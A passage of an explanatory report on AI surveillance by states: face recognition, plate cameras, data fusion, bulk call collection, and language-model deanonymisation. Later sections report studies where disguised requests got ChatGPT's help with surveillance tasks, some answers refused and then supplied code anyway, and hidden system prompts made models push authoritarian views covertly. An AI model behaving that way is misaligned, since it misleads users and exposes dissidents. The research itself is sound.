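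Officers can search recordings for a suspect's face, or set an alert for when a particular person passes a camera. Police intend the alerts mainly for missing people, such as those with dementia, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong police to introduce AI facial recognition to Smart View* (2026). But Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to activate AI facial recognition across expanding SmartView network* reports that the alerts can also cover a "person of interest".

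Officials argue that going through footage takes officers many hours, while software can do it around the clock. Police commissioner Joe Chow called the system a "safeguard for law-abiding citizens" and promised that it "won't be abused". Police credit SmartView with helping to solve nearly 2,200 cases and make more than 2,800 arrests since 2024. They reported those figures before they switched on face recognition, so the figures can't show what it adds. The figures also don't show how many of the cases officers would have solved without the cameras.

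The police apply some safeguards to themselves. An officer of at least inspector rank must approve each face search, and police can keep the resulting records for up to 180 days. Eric Lai, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, said in 2025 that independent watchdogs did not effectively oversee the force, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to increase the number of facial recognition cameras*. Chow also declined to disclose the system's technical limits, so residents can't easily judge its errors as Londoners can from the Met's log.

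Police may use the cameras for four purposes, including national security, which in Hong Kong can cover much political activity. The authorities have punished nearly 2,000 people for political crimes since 2019, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Li, a finance worker who was afraid to give his full name, told the news agency AFP that there were "no secrets left anywhere". Another resident, Saturday Zhou, was less worried because people in mainland cities had got used to such cameras, but still wanted officials to be open about how they use the data.

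### Protesters in Moscow and drivers in Tehran

Russia has used live alerts against people who were doing nothing wrong at the time. Cameras in Moscow's metro compare passengers with a watchlist, and in 2022 police began stopping people with a history of protest on days when demonstrations seemed likely, usually releasing them a few hours later. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases for a 2023 investigation and found that face recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters.

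It is difficult to prove that face recognition led to a particular arrest. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist, and police arrested him there a week later. He said they must have used face recognition to find him so quickly. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in 2023, partly because Russia had not explicitly denied it. Russian law did not require police to record their use of the technology, so Glukhin had no record to ask for.

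Iran uses car number plates to help enforce its rule that women must cover their hair. A UN fact-finding mission said in March 2025 that police and approved members of the public use an app called Nazer to report cars carrying women with uncovered hair. The owner gets a warning by text message, and police can impound the car if the owner ignores the warnings. The mission also reported drones over Tehran and face recognition software at the entrance to Amirkabir University.

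Iranian officials have talked since 2022 about using facial recognition to identify women without headscarves. The app for reporting these women in cars is better documented, and it relies on a person to see them. The app is closer to the Stasi's use of informers than to the cameras at Oxford Circus, although the car's owner can now receive a warning within moments of a report.

### What buyers do with Chinese systems

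China exports more AI surveillance technology than any other country, and Ryan and colleagues report that autocracies and weak democracies are especially willing to buy it. Ugandan police said that cameras from the Chinese company Huawei helped them find suspects after protests in November 2020. In 2025, the Taliban in Kabul showed BBC journalists a Chinese-made system that sorted faces by age, sex and whether they had a beard. Kabul's police said they had 90,000 cameras.

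To build a system like Xinjiang's, a government that buys Chinese cameras would also need checkpoints, identity checks at petrol stations and a huge staff of officials to visit people's homes. Police in democracies use cameras and face recognition too, so buying the equipment is weak evidence of how a government will treat people.

Some reported exports are still only plans. In September 2026, officials from China, Russia, Iran and several Central Asian countries met in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and listed nearly 20 digital projects they intend to pursue. Global Voices' *West-to-east energy, east-to-west computing* (2026) presents the meeting as part of China's effort to spread its data systems and technical standards. That may be right, but the list also covers farming, transport and health care, and it doesn't show that anyone has installed a new surveillance system.

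### Where popular accounts go too far

China has no national "social credit" score, calculated by AI, that rises and falls with each citizen's behaviour. Many Western accounts describe one, and this is the most familiar exaggeration, although Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, has pointed out for years that no such score exists. Some cities have tried points schemes, but the system consists mostly of blacklists and compliance records, many of them about companies. For example, a court can blacklist people who ignore its judgments and stop them from buying plane tickets. Lao Duan, the debtor whose face appeared on a Beijing billboard, was probably on such a list. If so, AI recognised him in the street but had no part in deciding that he was untrustworthy.

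Outsiders can easily mistake a prototype for a working system, even after seeing it themselves. A security researcher found an unprotected database built for police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. It showed that cameras had recorded the journalist Sophia Yan 78 times at one intersection, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). The personal details were real, but the site appeared to be a demonstration. The New York Times could not establish whether police had ever used it, according to a summary of its report by Charter97 (2026).

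Camera counts are also only a rough guide to how much face recognition is used. C4ADS cites an estimate of 700 million face recognition cameras in China, or one for every two people. There is no official total, and Ryan and colleagues put outside estimates for surveillance cameras of all kinds in the hundreds of millions. A camera connected to face recognition software may not be using it. Hong Kong police say they lack the computing power to run it on every camera at once.

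The mainland's network has had similar trouble with old equipment, incompatible software and weak AI, according to a May 2026 Financial Times investigation summarized by The Insider, a Russian news site. Local governments are now fixing this with new products that let police search footage by typing a description and that raise alerts about crowds, erratic driving and signs that someone may be suicidal. In the 12 tenders the newspaper examined, budgets ranged from about 1 million to 10 million yuan per district.

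Once a country has the cameras, adding better AI is fairly cheap. If each of China's roughly 2,800 districts and counties spent 10 million yuan on it, the total would be 28 billion, less than a tenth of the estimated 300 billion that the original network cost. In some places only the servers change, so people walking past couldn't notice the difference.

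## How do democratic governments use AI to watch people?

In democracies, courts, reporters and voters can object to how police use surveillance technology. US immigration enforcement is a good test of how much difference that makes. Its agencies have added surveillance tools quickly since 2025, and lawsuits and public records requests have made many of their internal documents public.

### A face scan on the street

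Since about June 2025, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer photographs someone's face or fingertips, and the app looks for a match in the records of ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Many of the stored faces come from visa applications, passports, airport cameras and Global Entry, a scheme that lets pre-approved travellers through the border faster. If the app finds a match, the officer may see the person's name, date of birth, nationality and any deportation order, according to *Mobile Fortify*, an advocacy group's guide to the app. The face recognition software comes from NEC, which also supplies the Met.

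It is unclear how many images the DHS face-scanning app searches in each scan. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the databases behind the app hold 1.2 billion images in total. DHS says the app searches only limited immigration databases, which are usually said to hold about 200 million images, according to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*.

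Officers had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, when Illinois and Chicago sued DHS over it. 404 Media's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* cites people who heard an ICE official later put the figure at more than 200,000 at a border security conference. Nobody has a right to refuse a scan. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* cites an internal document showing that DHS keeps each photograph for 15 years, even if the person is a US citizen.

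### A match is only a lead

A face match gives an officer a name to check. It doesn't confirm who the person is, because a stranger's face may also score above the threshold for a match.

The size of the database makes this worse. At an airport, the border agency's face matching service usually compares a passenger with the few hundred people booked on the flight. At the error rate estimated earlier for the Met's cameras, software with 300 stored faces would mistake a stranger for one of them about once in 17 million scans. With 200 million stored faces, it would do so about once in 25 scans. The app's real error rate could be lower, since DHS says it uses a high match threshold, or higher, since officers take the pictures in the street in whatever light there is.

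Officers scanned a detained woman's face twice with a facial recognition app during a raid and got two different names, both wrong, according to an official's testimony in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Conflicting results are a reason to doubt the app, but ICE officials have reportedly called a match a "definitive" finding of someone's status and said that officers may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it. Under that rule, a detained person has no obvious way to correct a mistake.

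DHS calls the app a lawful tool for accurate identity checks. Officials say it speeds up arrests and reduces detentions of people who have legal status, according to Newswav's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*. This is plausible in some cases. According to the complaint in *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), agents in Chicago stopped Jesus Gutierrez as he walked home from the gym without identification. He told them he was a citizen, but they handcuffed him in their car and scanned his face before accepting that he was telling the truth. The scan may have shortened his detention, though less suspicious agents might not have detained him at all. Testing the officials' claim would require counting wrongful detentions with and without the app.

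DHS did a limited privacy review before the launch, completing a privacy threshold analysis, a preliminary document for deciding whether a tool needs fuller study. Wired reported in February 2026 that the department had approved the app after dismantling its central system of privacy reviews.

### From the border to a protest

Function creep is the spread of a system beyond the purpose that justified it. Congress originally authorised DHS to use biometrics to track foreigners entering and leaving the country. The border agency spent years on trials, rule-making and privacy reviews for its face matching service, and let citizens opt out, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. If citizens agreed to a photograph, the agency deleted it once it had verified their identity. Mobile Fortify uses the same service on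 city streets without either protection.

The app almost inevitably collects citizens' faces. Officers use it to find out whether someone is a citizen, so they have to photograph people before they know. In October 2025, masked agents stopped two teenagers on bicycles near a high school in Aurora, Illinois. One said he was 16 and a citizen but had no identification on him. According to the complaint, an agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and the colleague pointed a phone at the boy.

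DHS has also planned a simpler app for local police. It shows no personal details, only an instruction not to detain the person or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. An internal document gives a launch date of September 2025, but it's unclear which forces, if any, have used the app. The number of forces that might qualify to use it is growing fast. *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies* (Ramm, 2026) tracks ICE's count, from September 2025 to December 2026, of the police agencies that can make immigration arrests during routine work.

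In June 2026 the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, acknowledged at a congressional hearing that the department had used face recognition on protesters. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that the department had found people at protests outside a detention centre in New Jersey who had also been at protests in Oregon. Anderson's *DHS document shares plan to give local police departments facial recognition tech* (2026) notes that the administration has repeatedly denied having a database of protesters.

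The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) denies keeping a database that tracks "domestic terrorists", but papers from a lawsuit in Maine make that denial harder to interpret. Carlyn Williams was one of the people who watched and recorded immigration officers there in January 2026. In October, her lawyers filed *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), which alleges that an agent phoned her and warned that she could end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist. It also alleges that he created a record about her in an investigative database, and that border officers later detained her and her spouse because of that record. The database was Investigative Case Management, built by the data analysis company Palantir. Agents labelled some observers "Threat to Law Enforcement, Professional Protestor", according to Engadget's *ICE is reportedly using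 a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors*. DHS called the case meritless.

Both sides could be right about the database. A record in a general case file can cause someone trouble at the border even if the file isn't a list of protesters. The damage came from the link between the case file and border screening. AI wasn't essential, since an agent chose to create the record.

In July 2026, three other people who had observed immigration officers sued DHS, alleging that it recorded them and then took away their trusted traveller status, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). In the Illinois case, the judge heard argument in September on the government's request to dismiss and set 17 November for a ruling, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*.

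### A map of people to arrest

ICE uses Mobile Fortify to find a given person's record, and ELITE, a tool built by Palantir, to search records for people to find. 404 Media described ELITE in January 2026, based on a user guide and court testimony.

ELITE is an example of data fusion. It combines addresses from sources including immigration files, a commercial database and the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Officers see a map with a pin for each potential target. Each pin opens a dossier with the person's name, photograph, date of birth and address, and a score out of 100 for the address. Officers can also draw a shape on the map to select everyone inside it.

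The score estimates how likely the person is to live at that address now, based on where the address came from and how recent it is. It doesn't measure how dangerous the person is or whether ICE has the right to deport them. A score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean that such addresses are right 80% of the time. Somebody would have to visit a large sample of them to check that. An ICE officer testified in Oregon that the score could be 100 and still be wrong.

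The officer compared the app to Google Maps and explained that a team would rather go where there were many pins than to a house with a single unlikely one. This makes sense if the aim is to make arrests. Suppose an apartment block has 20 pins, each with a 10% chance of being right. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 people lives there is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

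On average, though, only two of them will. Twenty addresses, each backed by too little evidence to justify a visit, can together make the building look like a good target, and officers who go there will mostly meet people they weren't looking for. Officers then end up using a tool for locating individuals to choose which neighbourhoods to visit.

Palantir is also building ImmigrationOS under a contract of about $30 million that ICE awarded in April 2025. ICE wanted the system to help choose whom to deport, track who leaves the country voluntarily and follow each case from identification to removal. The company's role is still growing, and *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes a new $45.8 million order.

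It is unclear how close voter records came to becoming another source for ELITE. ICE's investigative branch obtained 50.6 million voter records from the Justice Department and another 48.4 million elsewhere. A July 2026 report listed data from six states as "pending Palantir entry into ELITE", according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk*. An unnamed source said the data was never entered. Voter records would have been an odd choice, since very few registered voters are noncitizens. Palantir says it builds tools for DHS but doesn't control the data in them.

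### Cameras that remember cars

Flock Safety, an American company, sells license plate cameras to police, businesses and residents' associations. A typical camera photographs the back of each passing car. The software records the plate, make, colour and features such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker, so police can search for a car without knowing its number. Flock normally deletes this data after 30 days.

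Police forces can share their camera records with each other, so an officer in a small town can search thousands of other places at once. The officer enters a reason for the search, which is logged. In May 2025 a sheriff's officer in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman and gave the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety, and Flock defended the search as an attempt to find a missing person. Documents that came out later showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" over the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

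Police have also used the network for many other purposes. 404 Media counted more than 4,000 searches that local officers had made for immigration enforcement, although ICE had no contract with Flock at the time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined over 12 million searches and found hundreds connected with protests, run by more than 50 agencies. That is a tiny share of the total, but the count may miss some protest searches because officers can enter only "investigation" as the reason. In Kansas, a police chief used the cameras 228 times to follow his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend.

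Security has been another problem. In December 2025, 404 Media and two independent researchers found at least 60 Flock cameras streaming to the open internet without a password. Anyone who found the address could watch live video or download footage from the past month. These cameras were a different Flock product, which can zoom in on people and follow them. Flock said the cause was a misconfiguration affecting a small number of devices, and that it had fixed it.

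Flock says in its defence that police own the data, decide whom to share it with and leave a record of every search. It has also added filters to block searches about immigration or abortion in states that restrict such searches. The search records are a real safeguard, and outsiders discovered much of the misuse by reading them. But the filters depend on officers giving their real reason for a search. Police say the cameras help them find stolen cars, missing children and murder suspects. The cameras clearly do help sometimes, and a national search like the one that exposed the Texas woman could also find a kidnapper who had crossed several state lines.

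### Fifty vans in Britain

British police have been more open than ICE about face recognition, and have expanded it with less opposition. They scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before, according to an investigation by the Guardian and Liberty Investigates. In January 2026 the government announced it would increase the number of live face recognition vans from 10 to 50, so that every force in England and Wales could use them. London's Metropolitan Police has also tried fixing cameras to street furniture in Croydon, in the south of the city, instead of using vans.

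Ministers justify the expansion mainly by the arrests, which include people wanted for rape and domestic abuse. The Met's 962 arrests in a year, about one for every 3,300 faces scanned, are better evidence than American agencies have offered for Mobile Fortify. The police might have found some of these people without facial recognition, so it probably led to fewer than 962 extra arrests.

### A million calls an hour

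Israel surveils Palestinians on a much larger scale. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of phone calls from across Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud servers. People in the unit described its ambition as "a million calls an hour".

By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data may not have been phone calls, but if it had all been audio, 100,000 people, about as many as the Stasi employed, would have had to work full-time for a year to listen to it once. The military could instead store everyone's calls for about a month, or longer if it chose, and go back to a person's calls when it became interested in them. According to intelligence sources, officers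 used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza and to find grounds for blackmailing or arresting people in the West Bank.

Israeli soldiers in the West Bank have also used an app called Blue Wolf, which works much like Mobile Fortify. They photograph a Palestinian's face, and a colour on the phone shows whether to arrest the person, detain them or let them go. Former soldiers told the Washington Post in 2021 that units competed to take the most pictures.

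The case for bulk collection is that intelligence agencies don't know about some attackers until they strike. In 2015, young Palestinians whom Israel had not been watching carried out a wave of stabbings and shootings. The attacks helped to persuade Yossi Sariel, later the unit's commander, to track many more people. Sources said the stored calls had helped to prevent attacks, but the evidence is secret, so this is hard to check. The system was running by 2022 and did not prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. That was a serious failure, but the calls may still have helped to stop smaller attacks.

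Microsoft first said it had no evidence that the army had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August reports it ordered another review, and on 25 September 2025 it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. He also credited the reporters with information that Microsoft could not have seen itself, because it doesn't read its customers' files. The practical effect of the cutoff is less clear, because The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data off the Dutch servers within days of the first article, apparently to take it to another provider.

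### What courts, reporters and voters can stop

Some of these practices are uncomfortably close to those of the previous era of surveillance, and to those in Russia and China today. Agencies collect records about everyone before they suspect anyone, treat a machine's output as settled, and look up people who have protested. American officials don't run anything like the camps in Xinjiang. But the early steps, from collecting a face to linking it with other records, are so similar that no one could tell from the software alone which kind of government was using it.

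The clearest difference from surveillance in authoritarian states is that people can find out about it and challenge it. Nikolay Glukhin, whom Moscow police found after his protest on the metro, had no record of the search that he could request. In Maine, a court made the government hand over internal messages and answer questions under oath. The government's lawyers had first said that the threats to observers came from a few agents acting on their own, but its witness later testified, according to the plaintiffs' motion, that threatening to label someone a domestic terrorist could be an appropriate technique. In October 2026, a federal judge struck down the Justice Department programme that had passed state voter files to DHS. People can also challenge surveillance through local politics. Flock moved to cut about 18% of its staff that month as communities cancelled their contracts.

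These protections are weakest for the people under the most surveillance. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israeli elections, and most of the people on ELITE's map can't vote in American ones, so both groups depend on courts, foreign reporters or other people's votes.

Courts also act more slowly than surveillance software spreads. The number of police agencies working with ICE under the patrol arrangement nearly quadrupled in 14 months, while Illinois spent most of that time arguing about whether its case could go ahead. Even a change of government might not lead to the deletion of data that agencies have already collected. If the agents in Aurora did scan the boy on the bicycle, DHS can keep his picture until October 2040, when he will be about 31 and three more presidential elections will have passed.

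## What do general-purpose language models add to surveillance?

Most of the systems described so far look for something their operators specified in advance, such as a number plate or unusual electricity use. A language model can read whatever people write and draw conclusions that nobody wrote a rule for.

Suppose a woman posts on a local forum under a false name. She complains about night shifts on a children's ward, mentions months later that her tram line has closed, and another time asks how to stop a whippet chasing cyclists. A keyword search for "protest" would miss these posts, but a language model can infer from them that she is probably a paediatric nurse, work out her city from the tram line, and keep the whippet as a further clue to who she is.

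A few such facts quickly narrow the search. If each is true of one person in ten and the facts are unrelated, eight of them reduce 340 million Americans to about three people (340 million ÷ 10^8). Real facts overlap, so it usually takes more than eight. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Pseudonyms still protected most people, because somebody had to read their posts, pick out the facts and check them against a huge number of candidates. The 2026 study tested whether language models can do that work.

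### Putting a name to an account

Deanonymisation means finding the real identity behind a pseudonymous account or record. It is difficult to test because researchers need to know the right answer, which they don't have for people who hide their identity well. Lermen and colleagues got around this in two ways. They took accounts that people had publicly linked to their real names, and removed the names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. They also split single accounts in two and tested whether software could match the halves.

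In one experiment, researchers used an AI agent, a language model that can search the web by itself, to try to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from edited profiles. The users had all linked their accounts to LinkedIn, a professional networking site. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. It therefore identified 67% of the users (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision). Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile, for work that could take a human investigator hours.

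This doesn't show how much the search engine contributed, so the researchers also built a method whose stages they could test separately. A model summarises what an account's posts reveal, and software finds the most similar profiles in a large set. A model then compares the shortlist with the account and picks one candidate or none. The system ranks its answers by confidence so the user can discard the weaker ones.

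They compared this with versions of a 2008 method that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The older method needs data in neat categories, while the new one works on ordinary posts. The table gives recall when 99% of the answers are right.

| Task | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
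| Match a Reddit user across film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | near 0% | about a third |

The 45.1% figure may be too high, because the paper gives 33.0% elsewhere for what appears to be the same test. Both figures are far above the older method's.

The film result is low mainly because most people had revealed little. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Posting for years under one name therefore makes a person much easier to find.

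People who link a forum account to their CV probably don't care much about anonymity, and Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for more careful users. They expect precision to fall less, because a well-calibrated system should give no answer when it has little evidence. That is reasonable but hard to test on people who have never revealed who they are.

The team did test the agent on one group of people who had been promised some privacy, scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists it examined. The researchers judged nine of those names correct, but they couldn't be sure because they had no list of the real names to check against.

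In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they knew the correct identity behind each one. They tested 15 model set-ups, and the best five each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, presumably because their training data included information about those people. All 822 people had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so they too were easier to find than most.

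### Searching a larger crowd

A government would want to search far more than 89,000 people. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. With N candidates, the line that best fits the results is

recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

so each tenfold increase in candidates costs about nine percentage points. The same line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, though nobody has tested pools of that size. With a fixed threshold, face recognition produces more false alerts as the list grows. Here the researchers demanded more confidence as the crowd grew, so the extra difficulty shows up as people the system missed.

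The results so far also assume that the right person is always among the candidates. A police force that wanted to know which local residents were behind some critical accounts would mostly be checking accounts that belonged to somebody else. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is among the candidates. T is the share of those accounts that the system names correctly, and M is the share it names wrongly. F is the share of the other accounts that it names, always wrongly because their owners are not among the candidates.

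The researchers estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find 9% of the matches, and 90% of the names it gave would be correct. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match. A single false match among those would reduce the share of correct names to about 4%, so the estimate seems to depend on there having been none. Even with no false matches in 5,000 accounts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6 in 10,000, and at that rate more than 98% of the names would be wrong. The system clearly works on a short list of plausible suspects, but it is unknown whether it could reliably pick a few people out of a whole country.

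### The cost of reading a million people's posts

Identifying people is only one use of a language model. An agency might simply want to read everything a population writes in public. A rough estimate of the cost for a million people over a year needs some assumptions:

- Each person posts 100 words a day.
- A token, the unit in which developers price their models, is three-quarters of a word.
- The model costs $1 per million tokens. Prices vary widely, from around ten cents for small models to several dollars for leading ones.
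- A human reader manages 250 words a minute, works 2,000 hours a year and costs $20 an hour.

A million people would then write 36.5 billion words, or about 49 billion tokens. Processing them all with the model would cost about $49,000, or five cents a person. Human readers would need 2.4 million hours, a year's work for about 1,200 people, and would cost about $49 million. At the $420 to $840 a month offered in the Chinese advertisements for censors, they would still cost $6 million to $12 million.

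If people wrote ten times as much, both costs would rise tenfold, and the model would still be a thousand times cheaper. At $5 per million tokens, the model would be 200 times cheaper.

A determined government could always have afforded the 1,200 human readers, who amount to one for every 820 people. The Stasi had one watcher for every 57. Language models matter more for a city police force or a small ministry, which could never have hired that many readers but can easily afford $49,000.

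The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the posts and of acting on the results. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the population, or 10,000 people, spending an hour checking each one would cost $200,000, four times as much as the reading. An agency could save that money by not checking. Identifying the people behind a million accounts would also cost more than the reading, between $1 million and $4 million at the price Lermen and colleagues paid. It would be cheaper to read everyone's posts first and identify only the people whose accounts looked interesting.

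### What OpenAI found among its own users

Chinese police and courts already use language models, but outsiders rarely see how. OpenAI has published several cases in which people apparently connected to the Chinese state used ChatGPT for work related to surveillance. Mostly it helped them with paperwork and code for surveillance tools that would run outside ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes banned accounts that probably belonged to people in China. They wrote sales pitches for a tool that would read posts on sites such as X, Facebook and Reddit, look for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. One account also debugged code for the tool. The code mostly referred to a version of Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download, for analysing the posts. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone ever ran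 the tool.

Two cases in OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) involved only plans and documents, as far as the company could tell. One user wanted promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when certain people travelled. OpenAI couldn't confirm that either tool existed.

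Other users did ask ChatGPT to investigate particular critics. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT found only public information, which answered neither question.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", campaigns to harass and discredit critics at home and abroad. The reports claimed that 300 operators worked on these campaigns in a single province. They also said that teams there had tried Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and mentioned using AI to monitor and profile people. OpenAI found real posts that matched some of the harassment, such as a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, but it could not confirm the claims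 about AI.

These cases are good evidence that officials and contractors want such tools, but they reveal little about how many are in use. OpenAI called its October 2025 findings a "limited snapshot", and it sees only what happens on its own platform. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the people OpenAI catches increasingly seem to use several models. Reports about banned accounts also don't cover authorised customers, such as the American agencies that use Claude for intelligence analysis.

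### Can a model refuse?

A face recognition system will compare any face with any watchlist. Developers can train a general-purpose model to refuse some requests, a possible safeguard that narrow systems lack.

The law enforcement user ran into this safeguard in October 2025, when ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

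Refusals can also be partial. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings. ChatGPT gave them general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested refusal more systematically, putting 110 requests to the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. The requests covered seven areas, including camera networks, tracking individuals and inferring private traits. Half were plain, and the rest used tricks meant to get around the model's safeguards. A person read every answer and judged whether it gave substantive help.

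ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones, or 73 of 110 in total. It helped most often with requests that combined several areas, such as designing a social credit system (11 of 12). It helped with 80% of the requests about physical infrastructure and 44% of those about disinformation and censorship, the lowest share. Three answers contained a refusal followed by code for a narrower version of the request.

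A different set of requests could have produced very different percentages. Some of the requests were fairly ordinary. A city engineer might ask where to put cameras for the best coverage, and refusing would be annoying without making anyone much safer. Others, such as a request to secretly bug an apartment, were much harder to defend. The study measured whether ChatGPT would answer, so it can't show how much a paragraph of advice would help a police force that already employs engineers.

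An operator can also change how a model behaves by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States for authoritarian attitudes, using psychological questionnaires, invented scenarios and 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political topics. On the writing tasks, only about 1% to 8% of answers endorsed authoritarian views. The researchers then added a system prompt that told the models to promote such views secretly.

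Fifteen of the 17 models became more authoritarian. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to follow the prompt. The Russian model YandexGPT 5 behaved as before, and the researchers don't know why. It may just be bad at following system prompts, which would not be a reliable safeguard.

AuAu measures whether a model will promote authoritarian opinions, not whether it will help to watch people. A model might refuse to praise a dictator and still summarise a dissident's posts. But the finding about system prompts is relevant, because the government or its contractor writes the system prompts in a surveillance system.

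Refusals can also serve a government. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political requests that were identical except for the country involved. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the country was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests that expressed an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. A model like this makes it harder for citizens to organise, but the study gives no evidence that it would refuse to help the police find the organisers.

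### Models that anyone can run

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with suitable computers can download the model and run it privately. The developer can't monitor this use or stop it by banning an account, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues note that every copy includes the restrictions learned in training but not the filters on a company's own service. Users can also retrain the model to refuse less.

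These open-weight models are good enough for much of the work. The Llama version named in the "Peer Review" code was a small one from 2024. Two of the five best set-ups in the *AgentDoxx* test used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Contracts that restrict what an agency may do with a company's model have the same weakness, since the agency could switch to an open-weight model that needs no contract.

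Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers could block deanonymisation even on their own services, because their method breaks the job into summarising, searching and ranking, and each request looks much like normal use. They withheld their code and exact prompts for the agent, but expect that almost anyone will soon be able to deanonymise people this way. Models may also identify people without being asked for a name. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) examines whether they reveal who someone is as a by-product of harmless-looking analysis.

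Telling a model to protect people's privacy helps only partly. When Wen and Li did this for a sample of interviewees whom models had been able to identify, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it in its search results, where whoever ran the agent could read it. Removing the names of people, places and organisations from the interviews was less effective, and at least one model could still identify 85.3% of the interviewees. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved average accuracy, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

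Protecting the data itself may work better, because it doesn't depend on which model someone uses. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can download posts, look for automated collection and restrict bulk exports. These measures would make collecting posts harder for a stalker or a foreign contractor, but would do little against a government that can order a platform to hand over its records or has already bought the posts.

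## Does AI surveillance reduce dissent or crime?

Governments buy AI surveillance because they expect it to prevent crime and protests. It is hard to check whether it does, because police tend to install cameras where there is already a lot of crime or unrest. The most heavily watched places may therefore look the most troubled even if the cameras work. A useful study has to estimate what would have happened in the same places without them.

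The most thorough attempt to do this for dissent is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of face recognition in China during the 2010s.

### What police buy after a protest

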